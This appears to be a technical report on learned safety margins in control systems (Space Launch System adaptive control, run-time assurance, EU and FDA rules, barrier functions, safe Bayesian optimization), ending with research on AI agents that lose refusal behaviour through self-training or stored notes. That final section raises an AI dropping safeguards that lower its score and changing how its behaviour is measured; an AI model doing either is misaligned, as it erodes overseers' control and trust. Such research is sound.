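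The Space Launch System has a conventional controller whose gains follow a schedule that engineers prepare before launch. The adaptive part multiplies this controller's command by a single number k for each axis of rotation. With the limits left out and the filtering simplified, k follows

(1/c) × k′ = (tracking term) − (oscillation term) − (k − 1),

where c sets the speed of adaptation. The tracking term grows when the rocket departs from the reference model, which raises k and makes the controller respond more strongly. The oscillation term measures the power of high-frequency movement in the steering command, such as bending or sloshing fuel would cause, and lowers k. The last term is leakage that pulls k back to 1, where the conventional controller acts alone.

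If the tracking term stays at 0.4 and there is no oscillation, k settles at 1.4. When the error disappears, k returns to 1. A filter removes constant errors from the tracking term, so a constant disturbance cannot keep pushing k up for ever the way it pushed up the gain in the earlier drift example.

The law also has hard limits. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014) describes a version in which k must stay between 0.5 and 2.0. These limits come from the halve-or-double rule of thumb for gain margins, so the adaptive law can use that whole allowance. If the rocket's real gain margin were exactly 2, a k of 2.0 would put the loop on the edge of instability.

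NASA accepted this because k should move far from 1 only when the rocket isn't behaving as the model predicts. One of the project's principles was not to keep raising performance to the point where the loop oscillates, which is how the MH-96 set its gain. Another was to be able to turn the adaptive part off.

Staying between 0.5 and 2.0 doesn't by itself guarantee stability, because k varies during the flight. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA’s Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) therefore describes a separate calculation of how much the gain could vary with time, in the worst case, before a normal rocket became unstable. A mathematical proof covers the tracking and leakage terms in a modified form of the law. It doesn't account for the hard limits or cover the oscillation detector, for which the engineers used describing functions.

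Ordinary simulations also barely tested the adaptive part of the controller. Engineers usually simulate thousands of flights with random variations in wind, weight and other conditions, and the conventional controller handled these with little help from adaptation. The team therefore had to invent extreme cases. In one, the rocket was less stable than expected, the winds were severe and an engine's steering jammed when aerodynamic pressure peaked. The simulated rocket exceeded its load limit without adaptation but stayed well below it with adaptation. Across a range of simulated conditions, adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8.

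### Testing it in flight

In 2013, NASA tested the system on an F/A-18 fighter whose software made it respond in pitch like the much heavier rocket. The fighter flew about 100 trajectories, some normal and some with simulated faults. In a further experiment, described in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues deliberately made a real vibration of the aircraft unstable.

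The fuselage naturally bends about 9.5 times a second. Wall and colleagues measured this vibration in flight, then added a filter and a 25-millisecond delay to the control loop so that the controller would amplify it. They predicted that the loop gain would be about 1.5 times what the vibration needed to sustain itself. To stop the growth, the adaptive law would have to cut k to roughly two-thirds, which was within its limits.

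With adaptation off, the vibration grew until the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the pilot could feel it in the cockpit. With adaptation on, k fell and the vibration continued but was much smaller. In a more severe case, using a different sensor, k dropped to its lower limit of 0.5 and rose above it only periodically. The law reduced the vibration there too, but it could not lower k past that limit.

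The real aircraft did not always behave as the model predicted. When the team repeated the first test on a later flight with the same settings, the vibration was weaker and may not have been unstable. The aircraft had about 3,000 pounds of fuel left, compared with about 7,000 the first time, and the change in weight had probably altered how the fuselage bent. With the other sensor, the team had to try several delays before finding an instability, and the delays that produced it were shorter than predicted.

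The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, with the adaptive law active until the main engines shut down. The version on board had a slightly different filter, partly to stop k from oscillating near its limits. VanZwieten and colleagues report that k generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw for about 20 seconds as the boosters burned out unevenly, when it was still within the range that simulations had predicted. The roll axis was more active than expected, probably because of friction in the engine bearings.

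The Artemis I flight is good evidence that the adaptive law does little when the conventional controller is working. The rocket did not need saving, so the evidence that the law can save one still comes from the simulations and the F/A-18 tests.

### A simple controller that can take over

Run-time assurance gives the learning part of the system much more freedom. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control to a much simpler, verified backup controller before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In 2017, ASTM International published a standard for using this approach on drones.

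Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop the robot. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the main controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the robot travels another 0.41 metres and reaches 4.2 metres per second before the backup can act. It then needs 4.41 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the wall is 4.82 metres away.

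The guarantee holds however badly the main controller behaves, provided the monitor has accurate readings of the robot's speed and position and the brakes are as good as the calculation assumes. If an optimizer raised the assumed braking from 2 to 3 metres per second squared, the switching distance would shrink to 3.35 metres. The robot could spend more time under its faster main controller, and nothing would go wrong until it needed the backup. Then, in the worst case, it would hit the wall at 2.4 metres per second. The optimizer can be allowed to change the main controller only if it cannot change the backup, the monitor or the numbers in the switching rule.

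The Stability Overlay described earlier detects a bad controller by running it and measuring the damage. Run-time assurance is meant to switch to a backup while recovery is still possible, which requires a model of what the backup can do. The X-15-3 also had a simpler alternative to its adaptive system, but the pilot had to select it himself during an emergency, with unreliable instruments.

### The European machinery rule

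Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery addresses machines that change their own safety settings. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Annex III lists the safety requirements for machinery, and section 1.2.1 of that annex covers control systems.

That section requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. It also forbids modifications to the "settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations". The ban explicitly covers the machine's learning phase.

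So the regulation allows learning, and even some changes to safety settings. Suppose the warehouse robot stops whenever a person comes within 2 metres. It may learn a quicker route between shelves. It could probably also learn to stop at 2.5 metres, as long as stopping earlier creates no new hazard. But it may not reduce the distance to 1 metre to save time.

A robot can also use up its margin without changing the 2-metre setting. At 2 metres per second it needs 1 metre to stop. If it learns to drive at 2.8 metres per second, it needs 1.96 metres, and almost the whole margin is gone. The wording is arguably broad enough to forbid this, since the higher speed is also a setting that could lead to a hazardous situation. However, somebody has to notice that the speed affects the margin, and the section gives no method for showing that a learned change is harmless.

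Section 1.2.1 has further requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. If a safety component relies on self-evolving machine learning, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it before sale.

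### Approving changes before they happen

Medical device manufacturers in the United States normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that improves as it gets more data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

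In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to set out planned changes to AI-enabled devices in three documents. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, and testing and releasing each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. A version that fails its tests should not go into use. The plan can include automatic updates, but the device must keep its intended use.

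An optimizer might tune the threshold at which a hospital monitor sounds an alarm that a patient is getting worse. If it were trained mainly on complaints, it would raise the threshold, because false alarms are common and annoy the staff, while missed emergencies are rare. A change control plan could allow retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that each new version still detects at least 95 per cent of emergencies.

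By the rule of thumb given earlier, a version would have to detect every emergency in a set of about 60 recordings to support that figure. But if the manufacturer tried ten versions that each actually missed 5 per cent of emergencies, there would be a 38 per cent chance of at least one detecting them all by luck. The plan therefore also has to control how often the manufacturer reuses the same test cases. The guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they will keep test data separate from training data.

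The law also limits one kind of gradual drift. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise each generation could be slightly worse than the last and still be cleared.

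### What people fix in advance

| System or rule | What can change | What people fix in advance | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH-96 | The gains | The reference model, the permitted oscillation, and the lowest and highest gains | The gain stops, even if the loop is already unstable |
| Space Launch System | One multiplier per axis | The conventional controller, the adaptive law and the range of the multiplier | The multiplier stops, and the conventional controller keeps working |
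| Run-time assurance | Anything in the main controller | The backup, the monitor and the switching rule | The backup takes over |
| EU machinery regulation | Settings and rules whose change could not create a hazard | The limits of the safety functions, the task and the movement space | The change is illegal |
| FDA change control plan | The changes listed in the plan | The test methods and the results required | The manufacturer doesn't release the version, or seeks a new review |

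The engineering limits are mostly numbers, which a machine can enforce in a fraction of a second, but they can be wrong for the conditions. The MH-96 stayed within its maximum gain during the descent from 266,000 feet, when that maximum was no longer safe. The European rule prohibits changes that lead to a hazardous situation, so it doesn't go out of date in the same way, but people have to work out which changes could do that. The FDA's plans set a fixed test, but a monitor that passes it can still be worse for patients the test cases don't represent, or at a task nobody thought to include.

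## Can a learned safety margin come with a guarantee?

A learned safety margin can come with a guarantee, but the guarantee always depends on something the learner did not choose. For control barrier functions, this is the machine's actual braking strength, and for safe Bayesian optimization, it is a limit on how sharply performance can change from one setting to the next. Adaptive conformal inference and constrained reinforcement learning need less advance knowledge, but they correct the margin only after errors, so they suit harms that a system can survive many times.

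### Barrier functions and real brakes

A control barrier function is a function h that measures the safety margin, like the one described earlier for two drones, together with a rule about how fast h may fall:

h′ ≥ −αh.

Here h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number. Near the edge, h is small, so it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. If h always falls as fast as allowed, it shrinks like exp(−αt) and never reaches zero.

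For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The rule limits the robot's speed to αh. At 10 metres, an α of 0.5 per second allows 5 metres per second, and an α of 1 allows 10. A process that tunes α for speed will therefore raise α. If the process uses a model in which the robot can change speed instantly, every value of α looks safe, because the robot in the model can always obey the rule.

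Now suppose the real robot can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres. At the highest speed permitted 10 metres from the wall, the robot needs 10α² metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if α is at most 1. With an α of 1.2, it hits the wall at 6.6 metres per second. The limit on α also depends on where the robot starts. At 40 metres, α can be at most 0.5, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

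Obeying the rule all the way to the wall limits α more tightly than stopping in time does. As h shrinks, the permitted speed αh falls at a rate of α²h, and the robot must be able to brake at least that hard. At 10 metres, this requires an α of 0.71 or less. With α between 0.71 and 1, the robot can still stop in time, but it breaks the rule before it stops, so the proof no longer covers it.

The theorem behind barrier functions requires that, everywhere in the envelope, some action within the machine's real limits satisfies the rule. A controller that always picks such actions, and varies them smoothly enough, stays inside the envelope forever. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that researchers often don't check whether such actions exist. Without that check, the theorem establishes only that the system is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe.

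Kim simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square with ten obstacles. When the robot could change its speed at will, it had no collisions at any α from 1 to 5. Kim then limited its acceleration to 5 metres per second squared. Braking changes the robot's speed first and its position only later, so the controller applied the rule twice, with the same α each time. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision.

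| α | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

An optimizer in the first simulator would have no safety reason to stop at any of these values. In the second, it would at least get evidence against the high ones, although Kim points out that a row of zeros doesn't prove a setting is valid.

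### Letting a learner choose α

No single α suits every situation, so researchers have trained systems to change it as they move. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to tune a controller that plans ahead in steps. The learner sets the largest fraction of its value that h may lose in each step, and this fraction cannot exceed 1. That cap works like projection, because even at 1 the rule does not let h fall below zero.

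In a test with one obstacle, a neural network chose the fraction, and training lowered the trip's penalty score from 21,892 to 6,627. The network allowed a faster approach in the open but lowered the fraction near the obstacle, so tuning for performance made the rule stricter where the robot needed it. A second version improved almost as much, from 21,712 to 7,156, although its learned barrier settings hardly changed. Most of that gain seems to have come from other parts of the controller that were learning at the same time.

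The training score also penalized breaking the barrier rule, which encouraged the learner to keep some margin. But the controller could still break the rule, with a penalty, when no available action satisfied it. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues assume an exact model of how the robot moves and leave aside recursive feasibility, which means that a controller able to obey the rule now will also be able to obey it at the next step. So their results are good evidence that the trained controllers work in two simulated tasks, but they are not a safety guarantee.

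Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, check each candidate α before the controller uses it. Their system samples values near the current one. Four neural networks then predict, for each candidate, how close the machine would come to breaking the barrier rule over the next stretch of time, and how long it would spend moving slowly. A candidate has to pass two tests:

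- The four networks must roughly agree. Strong disagreement suggests a situation unlike their training data.
- The average of the worst 1 per cent of predicted outcomes must be acceptable, even according to the most pessimistic network.

After removing every candidate that fails a test, however fast it is, the system ranks the rest by performance and chooses the one with the least slow movement.

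Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials on each of four vehicles. Their method reached the goal in 93 to nearly 100 per cent of trials, with no collisions. On a wheeled robot, a fixed low α reached the goal in 23 per cent of trials and collided in 43 per cent. A fixed high α reached it in 17 per cent, and in most of the remaining trials the controller ran out of permitted actions. BarrierNet, an earlier method that learns the barrier's settings without this kind of check, reached the goal in 15 per cent and collided in 66 per cent. The methods differ in other ways, so the checks may not account for the whole gap. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate as high as 0.3 per cent.

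In theory, the machine stays safe indefinitely if each new α is safe for at least as long as the system keeps it. In practice, the system relies on the networks' predictions to judge whether that condition holds, and they can be wrong. The threshold for disagreement comes from 200,000 trajectories held back from training, and it guarantees that at least 95 per cent of familiar trajectories will pass. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar, dangerous cases that also pass. When no candidate passes, the system gradually lowers α, and Kim and colleagues state that this fallback has no safety guarantee.

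A margin can also shrink in step with what a system has learned about its surroundings. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, estimate an unknown disturbance from data and move the edge of the envelope inwards to allow for the error in the estimate. In the simplest case the edge moves by

ε × η² / (4α),

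where η is a proven upper bound on the error and ε is a number the designer chooses. Suitable new data reduce η, and halving it cuts the margin to a quarter. Good performance alone does not reduce η, so a long run of fast, uneventful trips would not thin this margin unless the data also made the estimate more certain.

However, α is in the denominator, so a process that raised α for speed would shrink the margin without learning anything. Calculating η also requires a bound B on how sharply the disturbance can vary. Zhang and colleagues think this requirement is not restrictive in practice, because B can be approximated from data. Research on safe Bayesian optimization, which needs the same kind of bound, gives strong reasons to doubt that.

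### Safe Bayesian optimization and the smoothness bound

Bayesian optimization looks for the best settings when only a few tests are practical. It fits a model to the results so far and uses it to estimate the score of each untested setting, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Safe Bayesian optimization must also never test a setting whose true score is below a fixed floor. For a robot, a score below the floor might mean a crash.

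The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. It starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe. For each setting it calculates a range,

estimate ± β × uncertainty,

and it tests only settings that the lower ends of these ranges show to be above the floor. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the set of permitted settings grows. The margin is therefore learned, and β determines how wide it is.

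The guarantee is that, with a probability chosen in advance, the search never tests an unsafe setting. It holds if β is large enough, where β is B plus a term for measurement noise. B must be at least as large as the norm of the true score function, which grows as the function becomes more jagged. Some such limit is unavoidable because any finite set of measurements fits both a gentle curve and one that plunges between two of the tested points.

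Estimating the slope limit from the same data tends to make it too low, because a safe search collects its data where the score changes gradually. Take the three-lag plant from the start of the report, which has a lasting error of 1/(1 + k) at gain k and becomes unstable at a gain of 8. Score each gain by 100 × (1 − error) and set the floor at 40. Gains of 1 and 2 score 50 and 67, so the steepest slope in the data is about 17 points per unit of gain. If that were the true limit, the score could not fall from 67 to 40 before a gain of 3.6, so the search may go there. At 3.6 it measures 78, which by the same reasoning permits 5.9. There it measures 86, which permits 8.6. Testing 8.6 makes the loop unstable, even though the score had risen with every earlier test.

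In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported that, as far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as always using 2. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function for each of three choices.

| How β was set | Runs with an unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2,862 |
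| By the formula, with B too low | 1,338 |
| By the formula, with the true norm as B | 0 |

The formula was meant to keep unsafe runs below 1 per cent, and with the right B it did. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out B from what engineers usually know about a real system. Choosing a huge B to be careful makes the ranges so wide that the search gets stuck. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on such a bound.

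Fiedler and colleagues' own solution takes the safety decision away from the fitted model. Their algorithm, LoSBO, permits a new setting only if

measured score − E − L × distance ≥ floor.

E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the steepest possible slope, and the distance is measured from the tested setting to the new one. Engineers fix E and L in advance. The guarantee holds because the true score at the tested setting is at least the measured score minus E, and it can drop by at most L for each unit of distance. The algorithm then uses the model only to choose which permitted setting to try next, so it can change β freely, even during a run, without affecting safety.

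L is still an assumption, and in the three-lag example an L of 17 would be dangerously low. But engineers can relate a limit on slope to a physical system, whereas the norm is abstract. Fiedler and colleagues also reject estimating L from the search's own tests, since those tests would already have to be safe. LoSBO has a simpler safety proof than SafeOpt but loses its theoretical assurance that the search will explore properly, although LoSBO explored well in their experiments.

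*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) does estimate B from the data, with a proof. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and takes a value near the top of the range. This value was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions. In a test on a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. SafeOpt made unsafe choices in simulation when its guessed norm was too low, and explored too little when the guess was too high.

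The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a "sampling oracle" for nature. The assumption is fairly natural for the 200 artificial functions, which were random, but much less certain for a machine with a sudden stability limit, which may be unlike anything the generator produces. The guarantee is also modest. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem gives a probability of about 89 per cent that a whole run is safe, and that figure holds with 99 per cent confidence.

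### Correcting the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about smoothness or about how the data arise. It adjusts the width of a forecast. Suppose a drone predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds and stays out of a circle around that point. Ordinary conformal prediction makes the circle wide enough to have contained, say, 90 per cent of past outcomes. That works as long as pedestrians keep behaving as they did before. The adaptive version also responds to each new outcome:

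α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, unrelated to the α of barrier functions, and γ is the speed of adjustment. err(t) is 1 if the pedestrian ends up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. α(t) is the miss rate the drone aims for at step t when it chooses the circle from past errors, so a lower α(t) means a wider circle. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so one miss cancels nine successes. The circle still shrinks a little after every success, like the margin of the delivery drone that had not yet crashed.

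The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, α(t) changes by γ times the difference between the expected and the actual number of misses. But α(t) cannot go far. Once it falls to zero or below, the circle becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and α(t) rises again. Once it reaches 1, the circle is empty, every outcome is a miss, and α(t) falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

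(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

If α and α(1) are both 0.1, γ is 0.05 and T is 1,000, this is 0.95/50, or 0.019. The drone will have between 81 and 119 misses in 1,000 forecasts, even if the pedestrians change their habits halfway through or move in whatever way causes the most misses.

That is a strong result for such a simple rule, but it applies only to the average. All the misses could happen on icy days, and the bound does not depend on how far outside the circle a pedestrian was. The rule also permits three misses in a row before the circle becomes infinite when it starts from 0.1.

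Rare harms are the main difficulty, because the rule relies on observed errors. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the bound after 1,000 steps is about 0.021, which is 21 times the target. It takes about 21,000 steps for the bound to shrink to the size of the target. If the first error is fatal, the correction comes too late. Engineers can instead apply the rule to a more frequent and harmless event, such as two drones coming closer than planned. They then need a separate reason to believe that limiting near misses also limits collisions, because the rule doesn't establish this.

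### Learning the price of a violation

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some average cost C, such as the number of risky manoeuvres per hour, at or below a limit d. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the reward, where λ is the price on risk from the drone example, and learns the price during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (C − d)).

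The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it, at a speed set by s. This lets the agent find its own way to satisfy the limit without anyone having to guess the right penalty beforehand.

Adding up the updates gives a bound much like the one for conformal inference. Over T steps, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit is at most

(final λ − first λ) / (sT).

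If λ stays within some fixed range, the average excess shrinks towards zero. In conformal inference, α(t) stays within its range because an infinite interval always stops the misses, but nothing equivalent keeps λ within a range. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the agent learns, since a higher λ reduces the cost only if the agent learns to respond to it. An agent that is stuck, or that has no way to meet the limit, can go on violating it while λ rises.

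Even an agent that does respond takes time, and the delay makes the cost overshoot. Suppose each risky manoeuvre is worth one unit of reward, the limit is 10 an hour, and the agent makes x of them. The agent changes x at the rate 1 − λ, and λ changes at the rate 0.01 × (x − 10). If training starts at the limit with a price of zero, the solution is

x = 10 + 10 sin(0.1t), λ = 1 − cos(0.1t).

At first there is no penalty, so the agent takes more risks. By the time the penalty λ reaches 1, x is 20, twice the limit. λ keeps rising because x is still above 10, which drives x down to zero, and then the cycle repeats. The average of x is exactly 10, so the agent satisfies the constraint on average while violating it half the time. Stopping training at the wrong moment would produce an agent that makes twice the permitted number of risky manoeuvres.

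Delayed correction of this kind makes a feedback loop swing, and control engineering offers a remedy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 that the penalty weight should respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. In the example, adding 0.2 × (x − 10) to the weight lowers the peak from 20 to 13.7, and the swings die out. The agent still overshoots at first, because it has to exceed the limit before the weight reaches its proper level. Most real tasks also have diminishing returns, which damp the swings even without this remedy.

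A penalty, whether people set it or the system learns it, also makes unsafe actions less attractive but still leaves them available. Kim compared a penalty with a filter that corrected a robot's actions as it moved through a simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, although this penalty was an extra term in the training reward and was not learned. With neither, the robot collided in 19.4 per cent of 500 episodes. Training it with the penalty to avoid breaking the barrier rule reduced this to 15.6 per cent. The filter helped more, reducing collisions to 10.8 per cent without the penalty and 9.8 per cent with it. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that could conflict with one another and to the gaps between the controller's decisions.

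### When tuning a margin is sound

| Method | What the system tunes | What the guarantee covers | What has to be right beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | α | Every moment | The model of motion and the limits on braking or steering |
| Safe Bayesian optimization | The range of permitted settings | Every test, with a chosen probability | The smoothness bound |
| LoSBO | The range of permitted settings | Every test | The steepest slope and the largest measurement error |
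| Adaptive conformal inference | The width of the forecast | The average miss rate | The target, and a way to observe every miss |
| Learned penalty | The price of a violation | The average cost, if the agent responds | The limit and the way of measuring cost |

Tuning a safety margin is sound under two conditions. First, the margin must respond to a safety signal, such as a measured miss, a violation or a proven error bound, and a better performance score alone must not be able to shrink it. Second, as with the repairs to adaptive control, there must be at least one bound that the optimizer cannot change. A learned penalty meets the first condition because it responds to measured violations. It meets the second only if the agent cannot change d or how the system counts violations.

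Several of these designs meet the first condition by separating the safety check from the search for better performance. LoSBO doesn't use the fitted model in its safety rule, and Kim and colleagues rank candidates by performance only after the safety tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, warn that methods which couple safety and performance tightly may violate the limits during learning. Their method builds on earlier work in which one part of the controller learns to perform well and a separate safeguard enforces the limits.

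Meeting these conditions does not make the fixed bound correct, and methods that avoid one tend to reintroduce it in another form. Tokmak and colleagues replace the smoothness bound with an assumption about the distribution that the unknown function is drawn from. Wang and colleagues prove that their safeguard works even when the maximum disturbance is unknown, because its corrective action grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the envelope. The proof assumes that the controller can apply as much force as necessary, but the robot approaching the wall can brake at only 5 metres per second squared.

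## Do AI systems lose safety behaviour when they train or rewrite themselves?

AI systems often lose some safety behaviour when they train or rewrite themselves, even if every task they learn from is harmless. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, models that trained on exercises they had created refused fewer harmful requests, and agents that reused notes on their past successes carried out more harmful requests. The loss ranged from a few percentage points to nearly half of all refusals. In a few settings, safety stayed the same or improved.

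*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction without any attacker. An agent could lose safety behaviour this way for at least three reasons, and each would leave different evidence. First, training on unrelated tasks may disturb whatever in the model produces safe behaviour. If so, engineers should be able to preserve that behaviour with little loss of performance. Second, the safeguard may lower the score, so the system learns to drop it. If so, changing the rewards should weaken or reverse that tendency. Third, the system may change how people measure its behaviour, in which case the score would improve but the behaviour wouldn't.

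### Training on self-made exercises

In Absolute Zero, a self-training method, a single model invents coding puzzles and solves them. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for puzzles of a useful difficulty. Shao and colleagues compared how four Qwen2.5 models responded to harmful requests before and after this training.

| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals to write malware |
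|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

A fall of 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 of its 400 requests and could by itself be chance, but safety fell in every comparison, including four more on another set of requests. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 malware requests to refusing one. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves, testing the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

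The models discussed above were not very safe to begin with, so those results show a weak safeguard getting weaker. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, that refused almost every harmful request. They trained the models for 500 steps on mathematical problems that the models generated themselves. Refusals fell from 99 to 70 per cent in Qwen3-4B, from 99 to 75 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 96 to 72 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. A second self-training method had a similar effect. When the Gemma model trained for 5,000 steps, its refusals fell to 61 per cent, so most of the loss came in the first 500 steps.

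Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models. They split each model's internal activity into many small features and picked out a set, less than 2 per cent of the total, that strongly affected refusal. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut refusals from 96 to 49 per cent, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. They then repeated the self-training with a penalty for disturbing the safety features:

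training score = task score − λ × (change in the safety features),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Refusals now stayed above 95 per cent, even after 5,000 steps. Task performance after the long run was 45.4, compared with 45.8 without the penalty. If dropping refusals had helped the models with their exercises, keeping them should have cost more than that. This points to forgetting, as does the content of the exercises, which gave the models nothing harmful to refuse.

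The penalty also led to wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report only that these stayed below 18 per cent at the strength they recommend, which could still be too many for a working assistant. The paper also gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports the same refusal rate, 69.85 per cent, for two different models. Its safety score counts only refusals, so a model could keep a perfect score while becoming less safe in other ways.

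Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, its rate of completing unsafe actions across 140 test cases rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. On phishing websites it rose from 18 to 71 per cent, but it fell from 44 to 13 per cent in tests involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and stayed at zero on social media. Each category had an average of 14 cases, so the changes in single categories could be due to chance.

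A short round of safety training afterwards repaired some of the damage, raising the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, a little below its original 64.

### Learning from past successes

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by storing notes on earlier tasks and reading the relevant ones before a new task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models such a memory and filled it only with notes on harmless work: 812 tasks on websites such as shops and forums, and 269 household chores in a simulator. They then gave the agents harmful instructions, with and without the notes.

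The agents carried out a larger share of harmful tasks in all 21 comparisons. In one set of browser tests, the share rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the household tests, it rose from 21 to 29 per cent and from 30 to 39 per cent. Some rises were small, such as those of less than 2 percentage points for two of the Qwen models on a second set of web tests.

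Long prompts can make models less reliable whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with an equally long expansion of the agent's ordinary instructions. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51 per cent when it used notes it had collected as it worked. The expanded instructions included extra constraints, which may have made the agents slightly more careful, but the content of the notes seems to have caused most of the loss of safety.

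Three annotators examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, to identify which notes were responsible. Most of these notes were instructions for completing a task, and they included nothing about when to stop. Some described actions that are dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting something, and others described routine sequences, such as opening a container and putting an object inside.

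In the remaining cases, the notes had only fixed the agent's formatting. Without them, the agent had done no harm because it had failed to produce a usable plan. These cases made up 0 to 17 per cent of the total in the browser tests, depending on the model, and 18 to 39 per cent in the household tests. The household results therefore overstate the loss of safety behaviour, because they include cases where the agent became able to do harm without losing a safeguard.

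Giving GPT-4o more notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. The effect over time was smaller. The agents usually became less safe early on, then levelled off without returning to where they had started. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out rose from about 52 to 55 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. GPT-4o became even less safe when its memory contained notes on carrying out the harmful tasks. Notes on refusing them prevented much of the decline, even when the memory also contained notes on carrying them out, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

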